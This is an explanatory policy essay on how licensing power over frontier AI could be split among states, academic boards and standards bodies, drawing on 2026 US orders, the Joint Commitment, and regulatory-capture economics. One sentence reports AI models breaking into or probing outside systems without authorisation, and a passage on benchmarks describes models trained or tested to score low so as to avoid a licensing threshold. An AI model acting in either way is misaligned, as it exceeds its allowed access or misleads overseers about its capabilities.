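# Dividing the Power to License Large AI Systems Among Governments, Academic Boards and Standards Bodies

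## What an AI licence is and who controls releases now

An AI licence is the legal permission that anyone must have to train, use or release a particular AI system. Governments have long required airlines, drug makers, banks and operators of nuclear plants to hold similar licences. Most proposals to license AI concern frontier models, the most capable models of their time, although each law or proposal defines them differently. Licensing authority is the power to grant or refuse a licence, attach conditions to it, and suspend or withdraw it.

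In December 2026, no federal statute required such a licence in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. Companies there decide for themselves when a model is ready for release, and federal agencies see some models early because the companies have agreed to show them. Replacing that arrangement with a mandatory licence would mean deciding who should have the power to stop a release. The candidates include national governments, coalitions of governments, boards of academic experts, and standards bodies, which write technical specifications, usually by consensus among their members. Dividing the power among several of them is one way to keep any single company from controlling the outcome.

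### How a licence differs from registration, certification and audit

A licence binds AI developers while they train and deploy a model. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) contrasts this with rules such as legal liability, which apply only once harm has occurred.

Registration is weaker than licensing. It obliges a developer to tell an authority what it is building, as the European Union's AI Act does for the largest general-purpose models, but does not let the authority refuse permission. Certification is an assessor's statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, which is a written specification of what a system or developer must do or how to test it. An uncertified product can still go on sale unless a law requires certification. In an audit, an examiner checks whether a company's controls work as the company describes them and writes a report, but cannot block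 a release. A copyright licence is different because the developer gives the permission, as when Meta lets outsiders download and modify its Llama models.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Certification and registration apply to the people who examine models and do not grant permission to release a model.

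A full licensing regime would probably use all of these tools. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, proposed three kinds of licence conditions: security against theft of the model, repeated evaluation during and after training (including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave), and monitoring after release. Smith also noted that a licence could cover the data centre, the training of the model or its deployment. Microsoft, for example, might need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI might need one to train there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Licensing deployment alone would miss some dangers, because a foreign state could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before anyone had applied to release it.

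### Six decisions inside any licensing system

However many licences a regime requires, somebody has to make six decisions:

1. Which systems and developers need a licence.
2. What the tests are, and what counts as passing.
3. Who runs the tests.
4. Who weighs the results and grants or refuses the licence.
5. Who can suspend or withdraw a licence already in force.
6. Who hears appeals.

One agency could make all the decisions involved in licensing an AI system, or six different bodies could each make one. Control over one decision can also influence the others. A company with no say over whether a licence is granted may still get the result it wants by writing the tests, or by choosing and paying whoever runs them.

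Any licensor will sometimes approve a system it should have refused or refuse one it should have approved. A developer wrongly refused a licence knows at once and has every reason to appeal. When a system is wrongly approved, the developer has no reason to complain and the people at risk may not know about the mistake, so correcting it depends on the body that can suspend the licence and how closely that body monitors the system after release. A regime with a good appeals process but no one responsible for suspending licences would therefore tend to correct only the mistakes that hurt developers.

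### How one company could end up in control

A single company can gain control in three ways: it approves its own systems, it steers the body that approves them, or licensing leaves it as the only company with a licence.

In the United States, AI companies normally approve their own releases. Lau and colleagues record two events from September 2026 that bear on this arrangement. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and then announced that it would not release its newest, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. In the same days, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned that model testing was poorly supervised, and that executives had brushed the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases. A company can evidently hold back a product it judges too dangerous, but the company making that judgement also has a schedule to keep, and outsiders learned of the staff warnings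 from a newspaper.

Steering the licensor is a form of regulatory capture, in which those a regulator oversees get it to serve their interests instead of the public's. This can happen without bribery. Smith pointed out that expertise in machine learning is mainly in industry and academia and is scarce in the federal government. A new agency might have to rely on the companies it was about to judge to explain the tests, and perhaps to supply some of its staff. Capture often benefits a whole industry, but one firm could gain the most if it supplied most of the expertise or had the easiest access to officials.

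Licensing can also leave only one firm in the market even if nobody does anything wrong. Much of the cost of tests, security rules and paperwork is the same for a small company as for a large one, and Smith warned that sprawling requirements "could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies". The remedies conflict, because taking approval away from companies generally means more outside testing, which adds to the costs that small developers find hardest to bear.

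### The licensing debate of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to wide attention in the United States on 16 May 2023, when he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a capability threshold. The agency could revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. Critics suspected that OpenAI, as a market leader, wanted licensing to keep out later entrants. Altman had said at the same hearing that new rules should not stop the work of smaller companies and open-source researchers. This partly answers the suspicion, but a capability threshold does not determine who writes the standards for work above it.

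A fuller case followed in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper identified three problems with frontier models: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and models spread quickly to others. It argued that regulators therefore need a standard-setting process, registration and reporting rules that let them see what developers are doing, and a way to secure compliance. It described self-regulation as a useful first step that was unlikely to be enough.

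They described two main ways to ensure compliance. A supervisory authority could punish breaches afterwards, with fines or by publicly naming offenders. Or the government could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. They thought a licence was warranted only for the highest-risk activities. Requiring one for the models of 2023 might have burdened developers out of proportion to the danger.

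That reservation is now weaker. In September 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without authorisation, including US and Australian government websites in OpenAI's case. People can still dispute whether break-ins during testing amount to the severe public danger that the 2023 paper had in view, but it is harder to argue that the danger is hypothetical.

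In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a legislative framework under which an independent oversight body would have licensed developers of advanced AI models. Congress did not enact it. Three years later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

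### The executive order of June 2026

The White House adopted early review of AI models without requiring a licence. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, was to lead the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Some officials had by then compared the administration's plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new medicines before they are sold. The order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June expressly ruled out such a system, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

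Under section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, security agencies decide coverage and tests. They develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then do three things, all of them voluntary:

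- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The section closes with a denial that it authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The details narrow the review further. Under the order, the vetting period of up to 30 days ends on the date the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. That may be well before public release, which is the endpoint described in PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous because of its knowledge of biology could fall outside it. Because the benchmark is classified, developers and researchers see the assessments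 only where the agencies think it appropriate.

Even so, a later president or Congress that wanted to require a licence could build on the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but describes the NSA benchmarks and the government-managed review window as significant institutional architecture.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, citing "certain aspects" that he did not like. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The review window shrank from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the final text. This looks like industry influence, but the evidence doesn't prove it. PBS News reported that Trump worried such a policy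 could weaken America's technological lead, and he could have held that view without prompting from industry. These accounts don't identify any one company as the cause.

On 4 August, officials completing the framework met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other firms at the White House to discuss how the government would review models before launch, and they had no plan to make the details public, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the result. Their complaint has substance even though the framework is voluntary, because the largest developers know what the government expects of a frontier model, while competitors that were not at the meeting have to guess.

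### Congress and the Joint Commitment

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a stronger measure that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, put a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cited a Reuters report. The talks had stalled by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

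On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, sought unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a fast-track procedure in which any one senator can stop a bill. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Lau and colleagues count two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked from this fast track. Cruz's objection is little evidence of how a majority would have voted.

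Also on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page voluntary agreement. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The six companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which later reports list under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to share its early models, did not sign.

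Mascellino (2026) lists the agreement's four points in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

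Signing the agreement created no new legal requirement, and the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Opinion outside the White House was divided on this voluntary approach. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, thought the framework was in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but left some questions open. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks (quoted in Duball). Even Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters the agreement was a start.

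Oversight of the pledges fell to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported. By the middle of the month it had begun work on a 120-day clock and had told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the September pledges, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from a White House statement:

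| What each company has committed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Put minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board that will check compliance | End of January 2027 |

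Ashley Gold of Semafor, in a report excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord "nonbinding" but wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to it. The deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, but the companies keep much of the control. Each company hires its own auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and because those standards are internal, six auditors could apply six different sets of standards. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

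### Who can grant, suspend or hear an appeal

The June order and the Joint Commitment both leave the decision to release a model to the company that developed it. An NSA designation does not block a release, and an auditor who finds the company's controls inadequate reports to a committee of that company's board. OpenAI made its own decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and could have reversed it.

The order gives the government no power to recall a model, but ten days after it was issued, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models. The order also expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, and it names no body before which a developer could dispute a designation.

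Courts may also make some of these decisions. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If the state succeeds, a judge will in effect have imposed a licence condition on one company. Litigation can also discourage companies from limiting development. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow their development of frontier models, four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing both companies, along with Google and SpaceX's AI business, of breaching antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. The case could matter to the six signatories of the Joint Commitment, because they have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards.

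## Splitting one licence into separate decisions

A law can divide the power to license AI systems in four ways:

- by function, so that one body writes the tests, another runs them and a third decides;
- by joint consent, so that a licence needs the agreement of several bodies;
- by territory, so that each government licenses systems for its own market;
- by stage, so that a developer needs one permission to train a model, another to release it and perhaps a third to keep it on the market.

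Most regimes would combine several of these. They protect against different kinds of company influence, and they fail in different ways.

### What each division prevents and what it costs

Division by function stops a developer from getting an easy test and a favourable decision from the same friendly officials. An agency that writes its own tests can leave out the ones that a particular model would fail. If other people write and run the tests, the agency can still license that model, but the failed test will be on record and its officials will have to explain their decision. But each body relies on the one before it. If the test-writers leave out questions about biological weapons, an honest laboratory will report that the model passed and an honest agency will license it. Dividing the work also takes longer, and after an accident each body can blame the others.

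Under joint consent, a developer that has won over one body still has to win over the rest. But this causes delay and more false refusals, since one overcautious body can block a model that all the others consider safe. The number of extra refusals depends on the voting rule. Joint consent also lets a large company obstruct its competitors, because it might need to win over only one body to keep a rival's model off the market.

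Dividing licensing by territory limits what a developer gains by capturing a single government. If American officials licensed an unsafe model, the European Union could still keep it off the European market. But developers would have to apply several times, which would burden small ones most. The protection is weaker for AI than for medicines. A country that refuses to license a drug protects its own patients, but if it refuses to license an AI model, someone abroad can still use it to attack the country's computer networks. Developers could also train their models in whichever country scrutinized them least.

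Nuclear power shows how licensing can be divided by stage. On 9 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave Long Mott Energy a permit to build a four-reactor plant in Texas. August (2026) reported in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that the permit "does not authorize operation" and that the company needs a separate licence for that. An AI developer with permission to train a model would likewise need a second approval to release it. This stops the developer from relying on an approval given before anyone knew what the model could do. By the second decision, however, the developer has already spent the money on training, and officials may hesitate to waste it by refusing release.

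Responsibility can also become unclear between stages. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in 1979, found that a plant could receive an operating licence while several safety issues were still unresolved. Two offices inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then shared jurisdiction over the plant, which the President's Commission called regulatory "limbo". The second reactor at Three Mile Island was still in that position 13 months after getting its licence, when an accident melted about half of its core.

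### One way to assign the six decisions

The table below shows one way to assign the six licensing decisions to states, boards of academic experts and standards bodies.

| Decision | State | Academic board | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems and developers need a licence | Decides, by statute and agency rules | Warns of new dangers | Defines how to measure a model's capabilities |
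| What the tests are and what counts as passing | Sets the level of risk it will accept | Looks for gaps in the tests | Writes the tests |
| Who runs the tests | Assigns an evaluator to each developer and runs any classified tests itself | Repeats a sample of the tests | Sets the skills that evaluators must have |
| Who grants or refuses the licence | Licensing agency decides | Must also agree for the most dangerous models | No part |
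| Who suspends or withdraws a licence | A second agency decides | Can demand a review | No part |
| Who hears appeals | A court or tribunal decides | Supplies experts who took no part in the original decision | No part |

This arrangement separates writing the tests from deciding whether to grant a licence, requires joint consent for the most dangerous models, and puts a different agency in charge after release. If power were also divided by territory, each country would fill in its own version of the table.

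Companies could still help write the tests through the standards body, but that body would have no say over any particular model. Developers could not choose their evaluators, unlike the six signatories of the Joint Commitment, who can choose their auditors. The state would take part in every decision, which looks like a concentration of power. How serious that is depends on whether the licensing agency, the suspending agency and the court are independent of one another.

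### Why two regulators can be harder to buy than one

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort made a formal argument for dividing regulators. They assumed that regulators are self-interested and may make private deals with the firm they oversee, and showed that splitting tasks and monitoring among several such regulators can leave each with less room to make such deals.

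The numbers in this simplified example do not come from their model. Suppose that hiding a bad test result is worth 10 to a developer, which will therefore pay up to 10 for silence. If only one regulator has the result, the government must offer that regulator more than 10 for reporting it. If two regulators have the result and either can report it, the developer must buy the silence of both. If each would gain just over 5 by reporting, their silence would cost more than 10 in total, so the developer would not buy it. With three regulators, just over 3.33 each would be enough.

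The government does not necessarily save money this way. If both regulators report and it rewards both, it still pays a little over 10 in total. It could halve that amount by paying only the first to report. Either way, it no longer has to offer any one official a reward as large as everything the developer stands to gain.

Laffont and Martimort's own model is subtler, because the two regulators know different things about the firm and cannot share what they know. A regulator who proposes a corrupt deal doesn't know what the other has found, and so cannot tell how much the firm would pay for silence. To be sure the firm will accept, the regulator has to ask for a small bribe. A modest official reward is then enough to make honesty more attractive than the bribe.

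The result depends on several assumptions. Some are in Laffont and Martimort's summary of their paper, and Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, spell out others:

- The firm knows something about itself that the government does not, and profits from keeping it hidden.
- Each regulator learns something different, and "Chinese walls" stop them from sharing it.
- Regulators propose only deals that the firm would accept whatever its hidden characteristics.
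- Each regulator's chance of discovering something is fixed in advance and does not depend on how the government organises the work.

AI developers meet the first condition, since they know far more about their models than any government does. The second would fail if one evaluator sent the same report to two agencies, because both would then have the same information. The last condition is also doubtful because few people can test frontier models. If two agencies had to split these testers between them, each might find less than a single well-staffed agency would.

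Hiriart and colleagues applied similar reasoning to division by stage. In their model, a firm chooses how much care to take, an official may inspect it before any accident, and the same official or another may investigate afterwards. One large bribe is harder to hide than the same sum in smaller payments, so the firm prefers to spread its payments out, which is easier if one official handles both stages. A separate investigator might uncover both the firm's carelessness and the earlier bribe, which makes the inspector harder to corrupt.

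Canadian aviation is an example of splitting these powers. The Department of Transport used to set safety standards, license airlines and crews, run airports and air traffic control, and investigate crashes, so it might have to find fault with itself. After growing concern about the department's independence from the industry, the government gave investigations to a new Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The same argument favours having one agency license an AI model and another investigate it when something goes wrong.

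### When more regulators make things worse

Adding officials can also increase corruption. Hiriart and colleagues discuss a 1993 model by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in which several officials control one firm and each sets a bribe without regard to the others, which leads to excessive bribery. This differs from Laffont and Martimort's result largely because the officials are selling something different. A higher total price protects the public when officials sell silence about a fault, but when they sell permission, developers with safe models have to pay it too. Under joint consent each licensor could sell both silence and permission, so a regime that made dangerous models harder to hide could also make safe ones more expensive to license.

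Even honest regulators can interfere with each other. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, compared one regulator with two and found that having two reduced the profit a firm could make from its private information. It also reduced allocative efficiency, or how well resources go to their most valuable uses. The paper is not about safety licences, but an AI regime could face the same trade-off if splitting the licence delayed some useful models or prevented their release.

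A laboratory experiment gives a more direct reason for caution about joint consent. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the common rule that at least two people must approve official business. At the University of Munich, 192 participants played ten rounds of a bribery game with the same partners. A player acting as a firm could offer a bribe. An official could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and grant a favour that earned the firm 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24.

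Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. When two officials decided together, the rate rose to 47% if each received the full bribe and 42% if they split it, even though either official could block a deal. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice stood. If the two had decided independently, adding a second official could only have lowered the success rate. Schikora concluded from the choices and messages that pairs were better at working out how to make the most money, and that this motive crowded out concern for others.

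Players earned about €14 on average and did not risk prison, so nobody should expect the same percentages in a real agency. But the experiment casts doubt on the idea that requiring a second signature is a safeguard in itself. It fits Laffont and Martimort's assumption that regulators must not share what they know, and suggests that each licensor should record its verdict before talking to the others.

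A company could also require two of its own people to approve dealings with officials. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put a second person on the briber's side of a similar bribery game. The second person made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

### When one inducement buys both regulators

Splitting the licence does not make bribery unprofitable if a developer can influence both regulators with a single payment. Suppose the developer pays 6 a year to run a testing laboratory that both regulators use, and each regulator values the laboratory at 6. Both believe the developer will stop paying if either reports the bad result. Each would lose 6 by reporting and gain only a little over 5, so both stay silent. The developer spends 6 to protect something worth 10, whereas two separate bribes would have cost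 more than 10.

In this example, knowing who pays for the laboratory is enough to influence both regulators, even if nobody takes money personally or makes an explicit threat. The same problem can arise if their staff hope to work for the same company, or if one politician controls both budgets. So before counting how many bodies have to approve a model, a designer should find out whether those bodies depend on the same thing.

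### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law made a single US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), responsible for promoting nuclear power, licensing it and regulating its safety. The AEC also developed and tested nuclear weapons. Regulation got the least attention, since the AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and to promoting commercial nuclear power, according to *Containing the Atom*, a history published through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history programme.

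During the 1960s, a growing number of critics complained that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that one agency should promote it and another should regulate it, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Gerald Ford signed the law splitting the AEC on 11 October 1974, and its two successors opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC took over regulation, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's development work and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

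The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, but four years later the commission on Three Mile Island found that the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still influenced how the NRC regulated and persisted among some of its senior staff. The NRC also relied heavily on the industry's own records for inspection and enforcement, and was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences. These findings show that Congress could create a new regulator without giving it independent information or a new outlook, but they do not show that a single agency would have done better.

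More recently, the White House has pushed the NRC back towards promotion with an executive order directing it to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. In September 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its reactor rules to carry out the order, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that regulators must license reactors faster to meet rising demand for power (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

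In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support their licence applications with test data from reactor demonstration programmes at the Department of Energy and the Department of War. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and their own, and that the NRC still evaluates safety itself. Reusing good data saves time, and having one body run tests while another decides is an ordinary division by function. But the Department of Energy inherited the job of developing nuclear power, and the president appoints the heads of both that department and the NRC. If the White House wants more reactors quickly, it can press the people who produce the data and the people who judge it at the same time.

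An AI regulator could start with a conflict of interest like that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models before release, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. If Congress gave the center the power to grant licences, one department would be both promoting AI companies and licensing their products.

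### A proposal to separate specifications, tools and evaluation

In July 2026 Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy proposed dividing oversight of frontier AI by function. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Duffy was a technology policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations. They were responding to plans, including one by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. They worried that companies would be paying for their own evaluations, much as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

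Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, called for a structural and financial separation of three functions:

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry would pay for them.
- Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for testing. AI companies would pay for it, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that could extend its tools to every evaluator.
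- Evaluation is the testing of actual models. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do it. For example, RAND's national security experts could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, and together they could coordinate evaluators in governments, universities and other nonprofits.

They did not say who would pay the evaluators, which leaves open the credit-rating problem they were trying to avoid. Their rule for specifications is much stronger. A developer that wanted easier tests could not threaten to cut the test-writers' funding, because it would never have provided any. It could still offer them expertise, which they might find hard to refuse.

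Separating the three functions does not by itself make a bad test result harder to hide. The people who write specifications and build testing tools may never see a particular model's results, which would leave only the evaluators with something to conceal. In the earlier example, the developer could then concentrate its whole 10 on them. Using several evaluators would help if each tested the model separately and could report directly to the licensor. Having them work together, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, is riskier, because evaluators who settle on a joint report are closer to Schikora's pairs than to Laffont and Martimort's separated regulators.

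The shared infrastructure has the same weakness as the shared laboratory. Every evaluator would depend on tools that the companies pay for, and Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to lend technical staff to build those tools. Common tools would make results from different evaluators comparable and save each one from having to build its own. But a flaw in the tools could mislead every evaluator at once, and all of them could suffer if a company stopped paying.

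Nguyen and colleagues partly deal with this danger by proposing agreements that combine several years of funding with access to the developer's models, including those it uses only internally, so that the developer could not quietly withdraw either one. While an agreement lasted, the developer would have little to threaten evaluators with. When it came up for renewal, the developer could refuse to provide both funding and access, and evaluators who expected to need another agreement might be careful not to offend the developer. A law that required developers to provide both would remove that choice.

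Other parts of the proposal resemble division by stage and by territory. Because models change quickly and the science of testing them is immature, Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model on one day. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations, partly because officials in Brussels or Tokyo would be reluctant to accept the verdict of an industry-funded American body.

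Nguyen and colleagues do not assign the licensing decision to anyone. They want three kinds of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A licensor would need all three, since a public rating might omit the finding that justified refusing a licence. If only the developer received the confidential findings, it would again decide for itself whether a bad result should stop a release.

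## Choosing which systems need a licence without shutting out competitors

A licensing law needs a rule for deciding which AI systems it covers. If the rule covers too few, a developer can release a dangerous model without anyone checking it. If it covers too many, small developers pay for checks on harmless models, and some may give up. Companies also have a stake in the rule, because a firm whose model falls just outside it needs no licence, and a firm that can easily get a licence may gain if its rivals struggle to get one.

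Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, ask whether complying with a proposed AI rule is reasonably likely to reduce the harm at a feasible cost, and whether developers can comply at all. Lawmakers could decide which systems need a licence based on training compute, benchmark scores, company revenue or intended use. All four are indirect measures of danger, and companies can manipulate them.

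### Training compute and its drift

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so a regulator can use it to decide who needs a licence before a model exists. According to Axios, Microsoft argued in 2023 that licensing should depend on a model's capabilities or specific risks, but proposed compute as a stopgap until people could measure those better. Experts told Axios that more compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

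The larger problem is that the same compute produces a more capable model each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on compute and on the quality of the training methods:

C = k log F + b

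Here C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in log F, and b is the quality of the methods. The value of k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, and b rose by about 0.297 a year among frontier models. A developer can therefore match last year's capability while reducing log F by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means using about a sixth of the compute.

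Suppose a law requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. After one year, a developer could match the capability of a model at that threshold with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. After two years, it would need about 2.8 × 10²³, less than 3% of the threshold.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mainly because the Llama families gave different values of k. At fiftyfold, the two-year figure would be 4 × 10²¹. A statute that automatically cut its threshold sixfold every year would write a rough estimate into law. The same researchers tested a way to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where the pace had not changed. Regulators would therefore have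 good reason to review a threshold after an alarm, but little reason to change it automatically.

As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, so a fixed threshold covers more small firms each year even as more capable models fall below it. Lowering the threshold to include those models brings in still more small firms. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, complained in October 2026 that a bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading frontier models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

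The gap appears smaller in Anthropic's own figures. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed most of a leading developer's models. It might still have covered the largest ones, as a commenter pointed out in reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about what the disclosure means for compute-based oversight.

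Developers also count their own training operations, so a company could train a large model, use its outputs to teach a smaller one, and report only the operations that went into the smaller one. Ho and colleagues excluded models made this way, known as distilled models, from their efficiency estimate because the extra compute could distort it. A standards body should write a counting rule that includes the compute used for the teacher model and for any computer-generated training data. The licensing agency should set the threshold itself, within limits fixed by statute, because the threshold determines how much risk goes unchecked. It would need to review the threshold at least once a year.

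Checking how much computing AI developers use could give some companies power over others. One proposal would have data centres report any customer whose computing passes a certain level. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing and also develop AI models, so they would be reporting on competitors. A fixed rule that gave them no discretion about whom to report would limit their opportunity to abuse this power.

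### Benchmark scores and perplexity

Benchmarks are standard tests of what a model can do, so they come closer to measuring danger than compute does. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a threshold based on them. But a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so benchmarks can't be used to decide who needs a licence to begin training.

Developers usually want their models to score high on tests. If a high score meant having to get a licence, some would want a low one, and they could train a model to fail or test it in a setup that lowers its score. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and how much computing power the model can use to answer.

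Whoever chooses the questions can also favour one company over another. In the same study, some of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and lower on one that involved images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A licensing threshold based on coding would therefore tend to cover Anthropic's models first, while one based on images would tend to cover Google's. The test-writers should include several kinds of task, and no single developer should supply the questions.

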